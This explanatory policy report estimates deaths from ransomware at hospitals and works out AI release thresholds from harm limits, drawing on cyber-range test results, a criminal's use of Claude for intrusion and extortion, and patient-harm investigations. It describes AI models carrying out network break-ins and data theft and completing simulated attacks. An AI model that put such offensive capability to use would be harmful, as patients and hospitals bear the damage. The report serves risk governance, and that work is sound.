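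This trial gives only limited reassurance. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI, so a modest benefit from AI would have been hard to detect in those exercises. Half of the people with AI had requests refused by the models, but criminals with an unrestricted model would not face refusals. The models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are also well behind the best ones of late 2026. The novices gained most at the start of each attack, where AI seemed to give them basic skills or the motivation to carry on. That could increase the number of attackers even if few novices can finish an attack today.

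In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including some in health care, and extort them. HIPAA Journal cites the security company BlackFog on what appears to be the same campaign. BlackFog calls it the first ransomware campaign led by AI and says Claude carried out the reconnaissance, the break-in and the theft. "Ransomware" is a loose label, because the criminal threatened to publish the data and did not lock the victims' computers. The campaign is good evidence that AI can do much of the work of an intrusion, but not that the attacks disrupted care.

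Most of the recorded criminal use of AI is fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses. WaterISAC's *FBI's IC3 Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report* reports that more than 22,000 of those complaints, with losses of nearly $900 million, involved AI. That is about 2 percent of complaints and 4 percent of losses. The true share may be higher, because victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI. These figures are of little help in estimating AI's role in attacks on hospitals, because a hospital that has lost its network can see that its files are locked but can't see what tools the attackers used.

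Attack counts are a rougher test. If AI were already a major help to ransomware gangs, attacks should have risen as models improved. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of the Cybench tasks, and by autumn 2025 the best model solved 55 percent. Between 2024 and 2025, Comparitech's worldwide count of attacks on care providers rose 2 percent, from 437 to 445, and the American count fell 1 percent.

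The count has risen faster since then. *Healthcare ransomware attacks up 14%* (Diaz, 2026) reports that Comparitech recorded 247 attacks on care providers in the first half of 2026, about 3 percent more than in the previous six months. The rise over a full year was larger, roughly 20 percent, because attacks had already jumped at the end of 2025. Subtracting the second half of 2025 from that year's total leaves about 205 attacks in the first half. Comparitech revises its counts as victims come forward, so some of this increase may come from the revisions.

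If American hospital attacks also rose by 20 percent and AI caused the whole increase, it would have added about 12 attacks and 23 deaths a year. But AI may have caused none of the increase. Attacks on American health care more than doubled between 2016 and 2021, as Straw and colleagues note, before AI was of much use to criminals. Attacks might also have fallen without AI, in which case it added more attacks than the increase.

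Attacks on health care suppliers have grown much faster. Comparitech counted 163 in the first half of 2026, nearly 35 percent more than in the previous half. Health-ISAC's *Cybercriminals Flock to Healthcare Businesses as Attacks Surge* reports that they more than doubled, which matches Comparitech's figures if the comparison is with the first half of 2025. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, a group that health organisations use to share information about threats, adds that hospitals now see more attacks based on impersonation. AI is good at writing convincing messages, so one would expect this kind of change if criminals were using it. But nobody has published the share of these attacks that involved AI, and gangs may simply have learned that attacking one supplier lets them put pressure on many hospitals.

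### AI's help to defenders

AI also helps hospitals and their software suppliers defend against attacks, which belongs in the formula because it lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. Models that can exploit a flaw can also find and fix it, according to CSIS's *Who Pays?*. If AI raises the number of attempts by 40 percent but better defences cut the chance of success by 30 percent, successful attacks fall by 2 percent (1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98). Lukosiute and colleagues think AI's net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial, but say that confirming this would take more data. Murray and colleagues left defence out of their first models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

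Hospitals may be among the slower adopters. Weiss says their main problem is a lack of resources, since they need money for experienced staff and new technology while maintaining old medical devices that are hard to update. An AI model can find a flaw in such a device in minutes, but someone still has to install the fix on a machine that a ward is using.

Defensive work can even create a risk when hospitals are slow to install patches, because criminals often study a new patch to learn which flaw it fixes. British agencies cited by Murray and colleagues found that a working exploit is usually on sale or shared in criminal forums within a week, while one device in ten may still lack the patch four months later. If AI helps software companies fix many more flaws, a hospital that installs patches promptly becomes safer, but one that falls behind has more unpatched flaws that criminals know about.

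An average can hide this difference. Suppose again that attempts rise by 40 percent, and that the 58 yearly attacks are split equally between well-funded and poorly funded hospitals. If AI halves the attackers' chance of success at the well-funded hospitals and changes nothing at the others, attacks fall from 29 to about 20 at the well-funded hospitals and rise from 29 to about 41 at the poorly funded ones. The total rises only slightly, to 61, but deaths could still rise noticeably if the poorly funded group includes many rural hospitals, whose patients have much further to travel for other care.

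Defensive benefits also depend on who can use a model. A developer can reasonably count these benefits if it offers the model only to vetted security teams. If it publishes the weights, it also has to count what attackers gain.

### Multiplying factors or asking for the total

Some people would skip the factors and ask experts directly how much harm a model will cause, partly because errors can compound when the factors are multiplied. Suppose each of four factors could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of nine. If all the errors are in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 81.

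Simply multiplying the factors also ignores how they affect each other. When attacks become more profitable, more criminals take them up. After a bad year, hospitals spend more on security and governments put more pressure on the gangs. An expert can allow for these reactions when estimating the total harm, but not when estimating only the chance of running malicious code on a server. Agreement on many narrow questions may also make the final estimate seem more certain than it is, if the experts would disagree about the total.

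These are good reasons to distrust a total that comes only from multiplication, but totals that experts estimate directly are also unreliable. Halstead and Righetti asked experts to estimate the yearly damage from computer worms directly, and they warn that all the results are highly uncertain because few people took part and the underlying evidence is patchy. When they asked participants to assume that the ability to develop elite exploits was widely available, the median estimates rose two- to fivefold. That ratio may be more reliable than the totals, because someone who overestimates the damage both with and without AI can still get the ratio about right.

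Estimating each factor separately also helps people find the source of a disagreement. Two experts who give totals of $100 million and $1 billion may be imagining different attackers, or may disagree only about how many hospitals pay ransoms. A developer needs to know which, because blocking help for beginners reduces the number of attackers, while blocking advice on destroying backups reduces the harm per attack.

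For hospital ransomware, much of the multiplication is unnecessary. Nobody knows how many times criminals try to break into hospitals or how often they succeed, but the product of those two factors is the number of successful attacks, which can be counted. The two remaining uncertain numbers are the percentage that AI adds to successful attacks and the deaths per attack. Experts could estimate the percentage by forecasting how many American hospitals ransomware will disrupt in the coming year, with and without a particular model on the market. If the model is released, they can check the forecast that assumed its release against the actual count a year later, but the forecast without the model will remain a judgement.

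## Turning a harm limit into a trigger for safeguards

Suppose a rule allowed each AI developer to add at most ten deaths a year from ransomware at American hospitals. On middle estimates of harm, a publicly available model without special safeguards would reach that limit once it completed 43 percent of its attempts at a standard simulated attack. On high estimates, it would reach the limit at 11 percent. On low estimates, it would stay below the limit even if it completed every attempt.

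### Test results, counted deaths, or a calculation that links them

The best argument for using a capability threshold alone is that a developer can test a model against it before release and let outsiders repeat the test. Nobody has to agree on how many patients an attack kills. But the threshold may be far too strict or far too loose, and the test results won't show which.

A trigger based on counted harm requires safeguards once deaths or attacks pass a set number, like the rule for dangerous road junctions. It measures the harm that safeguards are meant to prevent, including harm that no test designer thought of, such as that from a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at negotiating ransoms. But patients have to die before the safeguards begin. Hospital counts also vary too much by chance for small limits to work. Five extra attacks a year, with about ten deaths, would probably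 be indistinguishable from the usual variation. Safeguards would also come too late for a model with published weights.

A derived trigger is calculated from a harm limit. It is the test result at which a model would be expected to cause more harm than the limit allows. The developer can still test before release, and the rule has a stated connection to deaths. Anyone who thinks the trigger is wrong can point to the number they dispute. But if the estimates linking the test result to deaths are poor, the trigger will look more scientific than a guess without being any better.

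### Why harm limits should inform decisions but not make them yet

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that developers first set harm limits, which it calls risk thresholds, and use them to help choose capability thresholds. Developers would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

Harm limits are routine in other dangerous industries. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate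 to the benefit. Companies usually compare a risk estimate directly with the limit before they go ahead. American nuclear regulators also use limits indirectly, to work out which safety measures plants need. The paper's main recommendation follows this indirect approach.

A developer that sets a harm limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The limit also lets a company measure different dangers in the same unit, so that it doesn't spend heavily on one risk while neglecting a larger one. Because the limit specifies only the result, developers are free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

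The main argument against letting limits decide releases is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents to base estimates on, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers. Developers also have an incentive to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes this easy. Koessler and colleagues therefore want a limit to be one consideration among several. Exceeding it might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, without automatically blocking the release.

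The hospital studies weaken this objection but don't remove it, because the share of attacks that AI adds is still mostly guesswork.

Later writers have largely accepted this division of labour. The Frontier Model Forum takes a similar view, and Anterola and colleagues explicitly adopt the recommendation. The sharpest disagreement is over whether a threshold should have a yes-or-no cut-off.

### A trigger from a cyber range

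The July 2026 proposal by Anterola and colleagues is the most concrete so far. It uses The Last Ones, a cyber range built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the range as a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

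The proposal calls for stronger safeguards when a model's rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero. Each attempt has a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The harness, the software that lets a model run commands and track its work, stays fixed. Evaluators announce the number of attempts in advance.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
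|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7, with 10 million tokens | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The proposal sets the threshold at zero because no model before 2026 had completed the attack, so the first completions marked a real change. A threshold of 5 percent would invite arguments about why it wasn't 4 or 6. The rule would have applied to GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in the same month. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High under its own framework and added safeguards, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so no formal rule required it to restrict Mythos Preview.

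The proposal requires the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's completion rate to be above zero. For two completions in ten attempts, the interval runs from about 3 to 56 percent. The requirement is meant to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the matter, but a single completion is always enough to meet it, because a model whose true rate is zero can never complete the attack.

The number of attempts matters much more. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing ten times in a row (0.95^10). Testers would need 59 attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. A developer that wanted to avoid the trigger would choose a small number of attempts, so somebody else should set that number.

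Fixing the token budget and the harness makes results comparable, but criminals can choose their own. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap harness then closed the gap. A trigger should therefore use two tests, one with a standard set-up for comparing models and one with the best harness available, and the higher score should determine the safeguards.

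Anterola and colleagues also propose higher steps for models that find unknown flaws on their own and for models that break into hardened targets without help. AI systems have already passed the step for finding flaws, at least in open-source software, where one system, TitanCA, found 203 confirmed zero-days.

### The newest models and a harder range

The newest models appear to have no published scores on The Last Ones, because AISI has moved on to harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes The Last Ones as a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

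*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which is consistent with a true success rate between 74 and 100 percent. The five hours in the title are presumably its fastest run, since *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

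A model that reliably solves Zero Energy would presumably complete The Last Ones, the easier range, nearly every time. A trigger of "any complete attack" on The Last Ones therefore no longer distinguishes between the leading closed models, because they all meet it. It could still distinguish them from models with published weights. GLM-5.2, the best of these in June 2026, stalled after step 11 when AISI tested it, about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 had got.

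On AISI's tests, models with open weights were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If the same delay applied to GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, open models of similar ability would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match April's unusually large jump. Even so, restricting access to a closed model probably gives hospitals only months to prepare.

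Zero Energy is also an imperfect stand-in for a hospital. Some conditions favoured the attacker, since AISI disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a router misconfiguration gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. But the network also had no real users and none of the old equipment that organisations accumulate, and hospitals have a lot of both, so it is hard to say whether a typical hospital would be easier or harder to break into. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which matters more for today's ransomware gangs than what a model can do alone.

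### Release conditions and the 1.5 percent result

Anterola and colleagues give each release condition a factor for how much harm it allows. Public access has a factor of 1, and the expected harm under any other condition is:

harm under a release condition = release factor × harm under public access

The estimates below are for a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Some rows give a range because the estimate depends on the kind of attacker. Checks on customers stop nearly all beginners, for example, but a government's hackers can pose as a legitimate company.

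| Release condition | Release factor | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $136 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $68 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.3 billion |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The proposal compares these totals with $1 billion, the figure in the California and New York laws. To stay below that figure, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent (1 ÷ 67.9) of what public access gives them.

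The release factor has several parts:

release factor = access × ability retained × speed × chance of escaping detection + leakage

In an invented example, 5 percent of criminals get past the identity checks. They keep 80 percent of the model's useful ability, work at half speed because of usage limits, and escape detection 40 percent of the time. Multiplying these four figures gives 0.8 percent. If stolen accounts and resale add 0.2 points of leakage, the factor is 1 percent, which meets the target. If they add 1 point, the factor is 1.8 percent, which misses the target even though the other safeguards are unchanged.

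The researchers acknowledge that these figures are weak. The release factors are their own guesses, not based on measurements. Because the $500 billion baseline for yearly cybercrime is uncertain, the 1.5 percent target could be anywhere from 0.7 to 7 percent. The $1 billion figure in the law applies to a single incident, while the model adds up a year of mostly small crimes. The model also leaves out AI's help to defenders, but even if better defences cancelled three quarters of the harm from fraud and simple attacks, public access would still add about $31 billion in harm.

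The researchers also acknowledge a problem with the chance that a full attack succeeds. The harm total uses the 60 percent completion rate from the range, but multiplying their estimates for each stage of an attack gives 8.4 percent. They do not explain this sevenfold difference.

The trigger also depends little on the harm calculation. By the paper's figures, a model that never completed a full attack would still add about $50 billion in harm a year, because most of the harm comes from phishing and other simple crimes. A $1 billion limit would therefore have required safeguards long before any model finished The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues say their trigger would stand even if the dollar figures changed, so it is a capability threshold that has not yet been derived from the harm estimate.

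### Replacing the cut-off with a probability

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object to all yes-or-no cut-offs because they class a model just below the line as safe and one just above it as dangerous, although the evidence for both is uncertain. The paper also criticises developers for concentrating on spectacular new attacks, such as breaking into a fully updated network, and neglecting ordinary methods that AI could make more common. Hospitals have good reason to worry about these ordinary methods.

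The proposed alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of connected events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. New evidence about one event changes the probabilities of the others.

A small invented network for hospitals has three events: a model can complete whole attacks, criminals use it widely, and hospital attacks rise past a set limit. Suppose the chance that the model can complete whole attacks is 50 percent. If it can, there is a 30 percent chance of wide criminal use, and otherwise 5 percent. With wide use, the chance that attacks pass the limit is 40 percent, and without it 5 percent. Then:

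chance of wide use = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 17.5 percent

chance of passing the limit = 0.175 × 0.40 + 0.825 × 0.05 = 11 percent

If a cyber range then shows that the model can complete whole attacks, the chance of passing the limit rises from 11 to about 16 percent. If police find that criminals are using the model widely, the chance rises to 40 percent. The network can also be used to infer misuse from harm. If hospital attacks pass the limit, the chance that criminals are using the model widely rises from 17.5 to 63 percent.

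The method can combine expert opinion with data by treating the opinion as a number of imaginary cases. Suppose an expert estimates that an event has a 30 percent probability, and the researchers give that estimate the weight of ten cases. This is equivalent to the event happening in three of ten imaginary cases. If it also happened in one of ten real cases, the combined estimate is 4 out of 20, or 20 percent. The expert's opinion has less effect on the estimate as real cases accumulate.

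This approach would suit hospital ransomware, where the evidence on deaths is good but the evidence on AI is poor. But Jackson and colleagues don't propose a threshold, and their worked case concerns phishing. Using a network also doesn't remove the need for a cut-off, because someone still has to decide whether an 11 or a 16 percent chance of too many deaths calls for safeguards. The probabilities on most of the network's links would be guesses at first, as they are in the invented example.

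### A hospital threshold from start to finish

A derived trigger for hospitals needs a limit, the number of deaths per attack, a baseline, and a link between test results and attacks. The middle values for the first three are fairly simple to use:

1. **Choose the limit.** American laws use 50 deaths in a single incident. If society instead accepted 50 extra hospital deaths a year from AI, and five developers shared them equally, each could add ten.
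2. **Divide by deaths per attack.** At two deaths per attack, ten deaths come from five extra attacks.
3. **Find the tolerable rise.** With 58 hospital attacks a year as the baseline, five more is a rise of 8.6 percent.

No one has measured the link between test results and attacks, so the next step borrows the illustrative values that Anterola and colleagues use for ransomware against large organisations. Half of all attempts succeed without AI. Public access to a capable model adds 10 percent more attempts, and these succeed as often as the model completes The Last Ones. The rise in successful attacks is then:

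rise = 0.10 × completion rate ÷ 0.50 × release factor

For public access, where the release factor is 1, the rise reaches 8.6 percent at a completion rate of 43 percent. The next table gives the extra deaths per year for different models and release conditions. It uses the proposal's release factors for this kind of attacker, which are 0.55 for filtered access and 0.009 for vetted customers.

| Completion rate | Open weights | Public access | Public access with filters | Vetted customers |
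|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent, like GPT-5.5 | 9 | 5 | 3 | Under 0.1 |
| 60 percent, like Mythos Preview | 28 | 14 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 100 percent | 46 | 23 | 13 | 0.2 |

With a limit of ten deaths, a developer could publish the weights of a model like GPT-5.5, though only just. It could offer one like Mythos Preview to the public only with filters. It would have to restrict a model that always completes the attack to vetted customers. Working out where each release condition reaches ten deaths gives a complete rule:

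| Completion rate | Most open release allowed | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| Below 22 percent | Open weights | Further tests with the best available harness, because the developer can't undo publication |
| 22 to 43 percent | Public access | Protection of the weights against theft, monitoring for misuse, and bans for abusive accounts |
| 43 to 78 percent | Public access with filters | All of these, plus filters that block help with attacks and outside tests of how often attackers get round them |
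| Above 78 percent | Vetted customers | Identity checks, records of use, outside audits and notice to a regulator |

Ten attempts are too few to apply this rule. GPT-5.5 completed two, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 56 percent, and Mythos Preview completed six, which is consistent with a rate between 26 and 88 percent. Both ranges include the 43 percent trigger. A cautious rule would use the top of the range, which would put GPT-5.5 in the group that needs filters and Mythos Preview in the group for vetted customers. A developer that thinks this is unfair can run more attempts. Twenty completions in 100 attempts would narrow the range to between 13 and 29 percent, well below the trigger. At roughly $85 per attempt, AISI's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, 100 attempts would cost about $8,500.

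The formula also leaves out the help AI gives attackers who were already active. If AI raised their success rate from 50 to 60 percent, their successful attacks would increase by a fifth. That would cause more than twice the permitted deaths, even without any new attempts.

Even with these gaps, comparing the hospital limit with the dollar limit shows that other crimes need limits of their own. For a model like Mythos Preview, a limit of ten hospital deaths would allow attackers 72 percent of the access that public release gives them, while the $1 billion limit allows only 1.5 percent, which makes the hospital limit nearly 50 times looser.

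### How far the trigger moves

The next table repeats the calculation with other inputs, keeping the limit at ten deaths. The low and high rows use the extreme estimates for both deaths per attack and the number of hospital attacks. The other two rows change only the link between test results and attacks. In one, AI doubles the number of attempts instead of increasing it by a tenth. In the other, the success rate is 6.4 percent, Murray and colleagues' estimate for ransomware against smaller firms, instead of the usual 50 percent.

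| Inputs | Extra attacks allowed | Trigger for open weights | Trigger for public access | Trigger with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 0.3 deaths per attack, 20 attacks a year | 33 | Never | Never | Never |
| Middle: 2 deaths, 58 attacks | 5 | 22 percent | 43 percent | 78 percent |
| Middle, but AI doubles attempts | 5 | 2 percent | 4 percent | 8 percent |
| Middle, but a usual success rate of 6.4 percent | 5 | 3 percent | 6 percent | 10 percent |
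| High: 5 deaths, 91 attacks | 2 | 5 percent | 11 percent | 20 percent |

Hospital deaths give no reason to restrict any model if the low inputs are right, but with the high inputs, GPT-5.5 was already past the trigger for public access in April 2026. The trigger is even lower in the two rows that change the link between cyber range scores and attacks, although they use the middle estimates of deaths. Better hospital studies would help to rule out the low row, but they wouldn't settle how a score on a cyber range translates into attacks. That would take evidence about how often criminals with a given model succeed against real organisations.

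Access for vetted customers stays under the limit in every row, and this looks like the only firm result, but it depends on the release factor of 0.009. If the checks were ten times leakier and AI doubled the number of attempts, a model that always completed the attack would add about 21 deaths a year on the middle inputs. An audit of who gets through the checks would therefore be more useful than another round of model tests.

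The newest models create a further problem. Once every leading model completes The Last Ones nearly every time, the completion rate can't rise any further, but the number of attempts and the success rate against real hospitals still can. Switching to Zero Energy would make the models' scores differ again for a while. It would also require a new link between completion rate and harm, because a 43 percent success rate on a hardened network implies much more danger than the same rate on a weak one.

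### Who should choose the limit

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate choice to set the limit, because the decision involves judgements about the value of a life and about how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Developers already make these judgements without stating them. They would also gain from a loose limit, while patients who have no say would bear the risk. Some developers have published numbers, though. Jackson and colleagues report that xAI's framework sets its threshold for catastrophic misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its figure for deaths is twice the one in California law.

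A regulator could set a harm limit by looking at the risks people already accept, copying a limit from another industry, or weighing costs against benefits. Copying is the most common method, but it works badly here. Many regulators limit each person's risk of death to one in a million a year. Across about 340 million Americans, that would allow about 340 deaths a year, nearly three times the estimated toll of all hospital ransomware. Such a limit makes sense for a power station, where only the people nearby face much risk, but almost anyone may need a hospital. Limits for large accidents are also inconsistent, as the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people varies by a factor of 100,000 between industries and countries.

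American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for risks to people in schools, hospitals and prisons, who are especially vulnerable. This precedent supports a lower limit for deaths from hospital attacks than for deaths in general.

Weighing costs and benefits is harder for AI than for ships or aircraft. Maritime regulators used the revenue of airlines, which have good accident records, to estimate how much benefit society expects for each death it accepts. An AI developer's revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery or a repaired software flaw. A regulator could reasonably start with a provisional figure such as 50 deaths a year, consult hospitals and patients, and publish its reasons so that others can contest them.

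### Dividing the limit among developers

The worked case gives each of five developers an equal share. This is simple, but a sixth developer would either raise the total to 60 deaths or reduce everyone else's share. Setting shares in proportion to number of users would reflect each company's share of the market more closely, but it would allow the largest companies to cause the most harm. A regulator could also keep the whole limit in one pool and approve releases until the expected deaths reached it, which would reward whoever released first.

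If each developer measures only what its own model adds, harm that several models enable can go uncounted. Suppose two equally capable models are on the market, and either alone would enable 25 extra attacks a year. If one developer withdrew its model, criminals would switch to the other and the attacks would continue. Each developer could truthfully report that its own model added nothing, although the two together add 25 attacks and 50 deaths. Koessler and colleagues similarly warn that if developers count their rivals' expected models as part of the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

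A fairer method would measure the total harm from all such models against a baseline without any of them, then divide it among the developers whose models can do the work. In this example, each developer would be responsible for 25 deaths, and both would exceed a share of ten. Each developer should get one share regardless of how many models it has, or a company could get more shares by releasing more models.

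American space regulators once faced a simpler version of the choice. They limited the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in a rocket launch to 30 in a million each, then replaced these limits with a combined one of 100 in a million. This kept the total about the same and let operators decide where to reduce the risk. A combined limit is harder to apply to AI because the risks come from competing companies, and none of them controls the total. Attackers can also keep using published weights for years, so a developer would have to count them against its share every year, even after it had stopped offering the model itself.

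## Tracing harm to an attack and to an AI model

To check a threshold after a model's release, we have to compare the harm the threshold was meant to allow with the harm that followed. For a limit of ten hospital deaths a year per developer, someone would have to show that attacks killed patients and that an AI model made some of those attacks possible. In Düsseldorf, Alabama and London, investigators looked closely for a link between an attack and a death, using a different standard of proof each time.

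### The patient sent from Düsseldorf to Wuppertal

On 10 September 2020, Düsseldorf University Hospital discovered ransomware on its network, which corrupted 30 servers. The attackers had apparently meant to hit the hospital's parent university, because they addressed their ransom note to it. When police told them they had disabled a hospital, the attackers handed over the decryption key and disappeared, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*. The emergency department was still closed for 13 days.

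On 11 September an ambulance crew had to take a 78-year-old woman with a life-threatening aortic aneurysm, a weak and bulging section of the body's main artery, to Wuppertal, 32 kilometres away. Her treatment began about an hour late, and she died soon afterwards. Prosecutors in Cologne took over the case and investigated unknown suspects for involuntary manslaughter, The Local reported. They also investigated whether the hospital was partly to blame. The attackers had used a remote-access software flaw that had been public since January. The hospital said it had installed the fix as soon as it came out, so the attackers may have broken in before then and waited.

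The investigation lasted two months. Teichmann (2025) explains in *Cyberangriffe auf Kliniken* that prosecutors dropped the case because they could not prove the causal link with the certainty that criminal law requires. The Cyber Law Toolkit reports the stronger finding that the patient was so ill she "likely would have died anyway".

The attack may have harmed the patient even if the stronger finding is correct. Suppose prompt treatment would have given her a 30 percent chance of survival and the delay removed it. Prosecutors would be right to drop the case, but a count of expected deaths should still include 0.3 for her. The 30 percent is invented, and neither account gives her actual chances.

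### A birth during the Springhill attack

Ransomware hit Springhill Memorial Hospital in Mobile, Alabama, on 9 July 2019. The hospital told reporters the same day that patient care was unaffected. Teiranni Kidd arrived a week later to give birth, and afterwards sued the hospital and her obstetrician. Her *First Amended Complaint* alleges that nobody told her about the attack. Staff at the nurses' station could normally watch a baby's heart rate on a screen, but during the outage the only record was a paper strip beside the bed.

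The baby's heart rate began to drop repeatedly at about 9.30 am on 17 July. The strip recording her heart rate has significant gaps from 10.31 until the birth almost an hour later. The girl, Nicko Silar, had the umbilical cord around her neck and suffered severe brain damage. She died nine months later.

The obstetrician texted the nurse manager that she would have performed a caesarean if she had seen the readout. In another message, she wrote, "This was preventable," according to press coverage quoted in Schneier's *A Death Due to Ransomware*. AP's *Suit blames baby's death on cyberattack at Alabama hospital* reports that the hospital blamed the obstetrician, who knew about the attack, and that she denied doing anything to hurt the baby.

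The lawsuit depended on whether negligence caused the injury, which is a separate question from whether the attack did. Alabama courts require evidence that negligence "probably caused" the harm. In *McAfee v. Baptist Medical Center* (1994), the Alabama Supreme Court repeated that rule and declined to adopt the "loss of chance" doctrine, under which patients can claim for losing a chance of recovery even if they would probably not have recovered. Under a later Alabama ruling, available on FindLaw, the evidence must also favour one explanation over the others. This is hard to prove when a computer outage, a busy ward and a doctor's decisions may all have contributed.

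The two sides agreed on 15 April 2024 to settle for an undisclosed amount, so there was no verdict on what caused the death. A month later Kidd told the court that the hospital had not paid, according to *Hospital hasn't paid ransomware settlement, patient says* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2024).

The Minnesota mortality study could not have counted a death like Nicko Silar's, because Medicare covers very few children and the death came long after any 30-day limit.

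### The changing harm counts at Synnovis

In early June 2024 a ransomware attack by the Qilin gang disabled the systems of Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Two hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, and doctors in six boroughs could not order blood tests. NHS staff reported incidents they linked to the attack and graded the severity of the harm. Severe harm means long-term or permanent damage likely to shorten the patient's life, while low harm is mild and brief.

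| Figures published | Severe | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 0 | 5 | 114 |
| January 2025 | 2 | 11 | More than 120 |
| June 2025 | 1 | 14 | 155 |

*Synnovis attack led to at least five cases of 'moderate' patient harm* (Digital Health News, 2024) gives the first count. Clinicians doubted it at the time, and Clover (2025) writes that only five moderate cases would have been "pretty miraculous" with so many procedures delayed. *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (Digital Health News, 2025) reports that the January figures come from data Bloomberg obtained. Clover could not tell whether the increase reflected new cases or an error in the earlier release. The later fall from two severe cases to one may mean that reviewers downgraded a case.

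The June total of 170 comes from nearly 600 reported incidents, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack* (2025). That total equals about 1.4 percent of the appointments and procedures that the two trusts postponed. Either most of the delays did no harm, or staff never connected much of the harm with the attack.

In the same month, the trust that runs King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) reports that the trust's investigators found several contributing factors, including "a long wait for a blood test result". The trust withheld the other factors to protect the patient's confidentiality, according to The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS* (2025), so outsiders can't judge how much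 the delay mattered. The death is probably the one severe case in the table, because that case had prompted the investigation at King's. If so, adding it to the 170 would count the patient twice.

### How 69 deaths can leave no provable case

| Inquiry | What it had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Düsseldorf, criminal investigation | The delay caused the death, with enough certainty for a conviction | Dropped |
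| Springhill, civil lawsuit | Negligence probably caused the injury | Settled |
| Synnovis, hospital safety review | The delay was one contributing factor | One death confirmed |
| Minnesota study, statistical comparison | Deaths rose by more than chance would explain | 69 to 76 Medicare deaths |

These results are compatible. About 6 percent of the 5,430 patients in the Minnesota study, or 326 people, would have died even without the attacks, and the attacks added 69 deaths. The hospital records don't show which deaths were the added ones. A death picked at random from the 395 has about a 17 percent chance of being one of the 69.

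An Alabama court would require a probability of more than 50 percent that the attack caused the death, so all 69 families would lose if they relied on these figures alone. Statistics alone could meet that standard only if an attack more than doubled a patient's risk of death.

Individual investigations work better when a patient's care failed in an identifiable way, such as a late blood test or a heart monitor that nobody could see. They can also find a death at a hospital too small for statistical analysis. But someone first has to suspect that the attack contributed to the harm. Besides the loss of electronic reporting systems, Straw and colleagues mention that staff were silenced and that there was confusion about where to report harm. If a stroke patient dies in a crowded hospital ten miles from the attack, staff there may have no reason to connect the death with ransomware.

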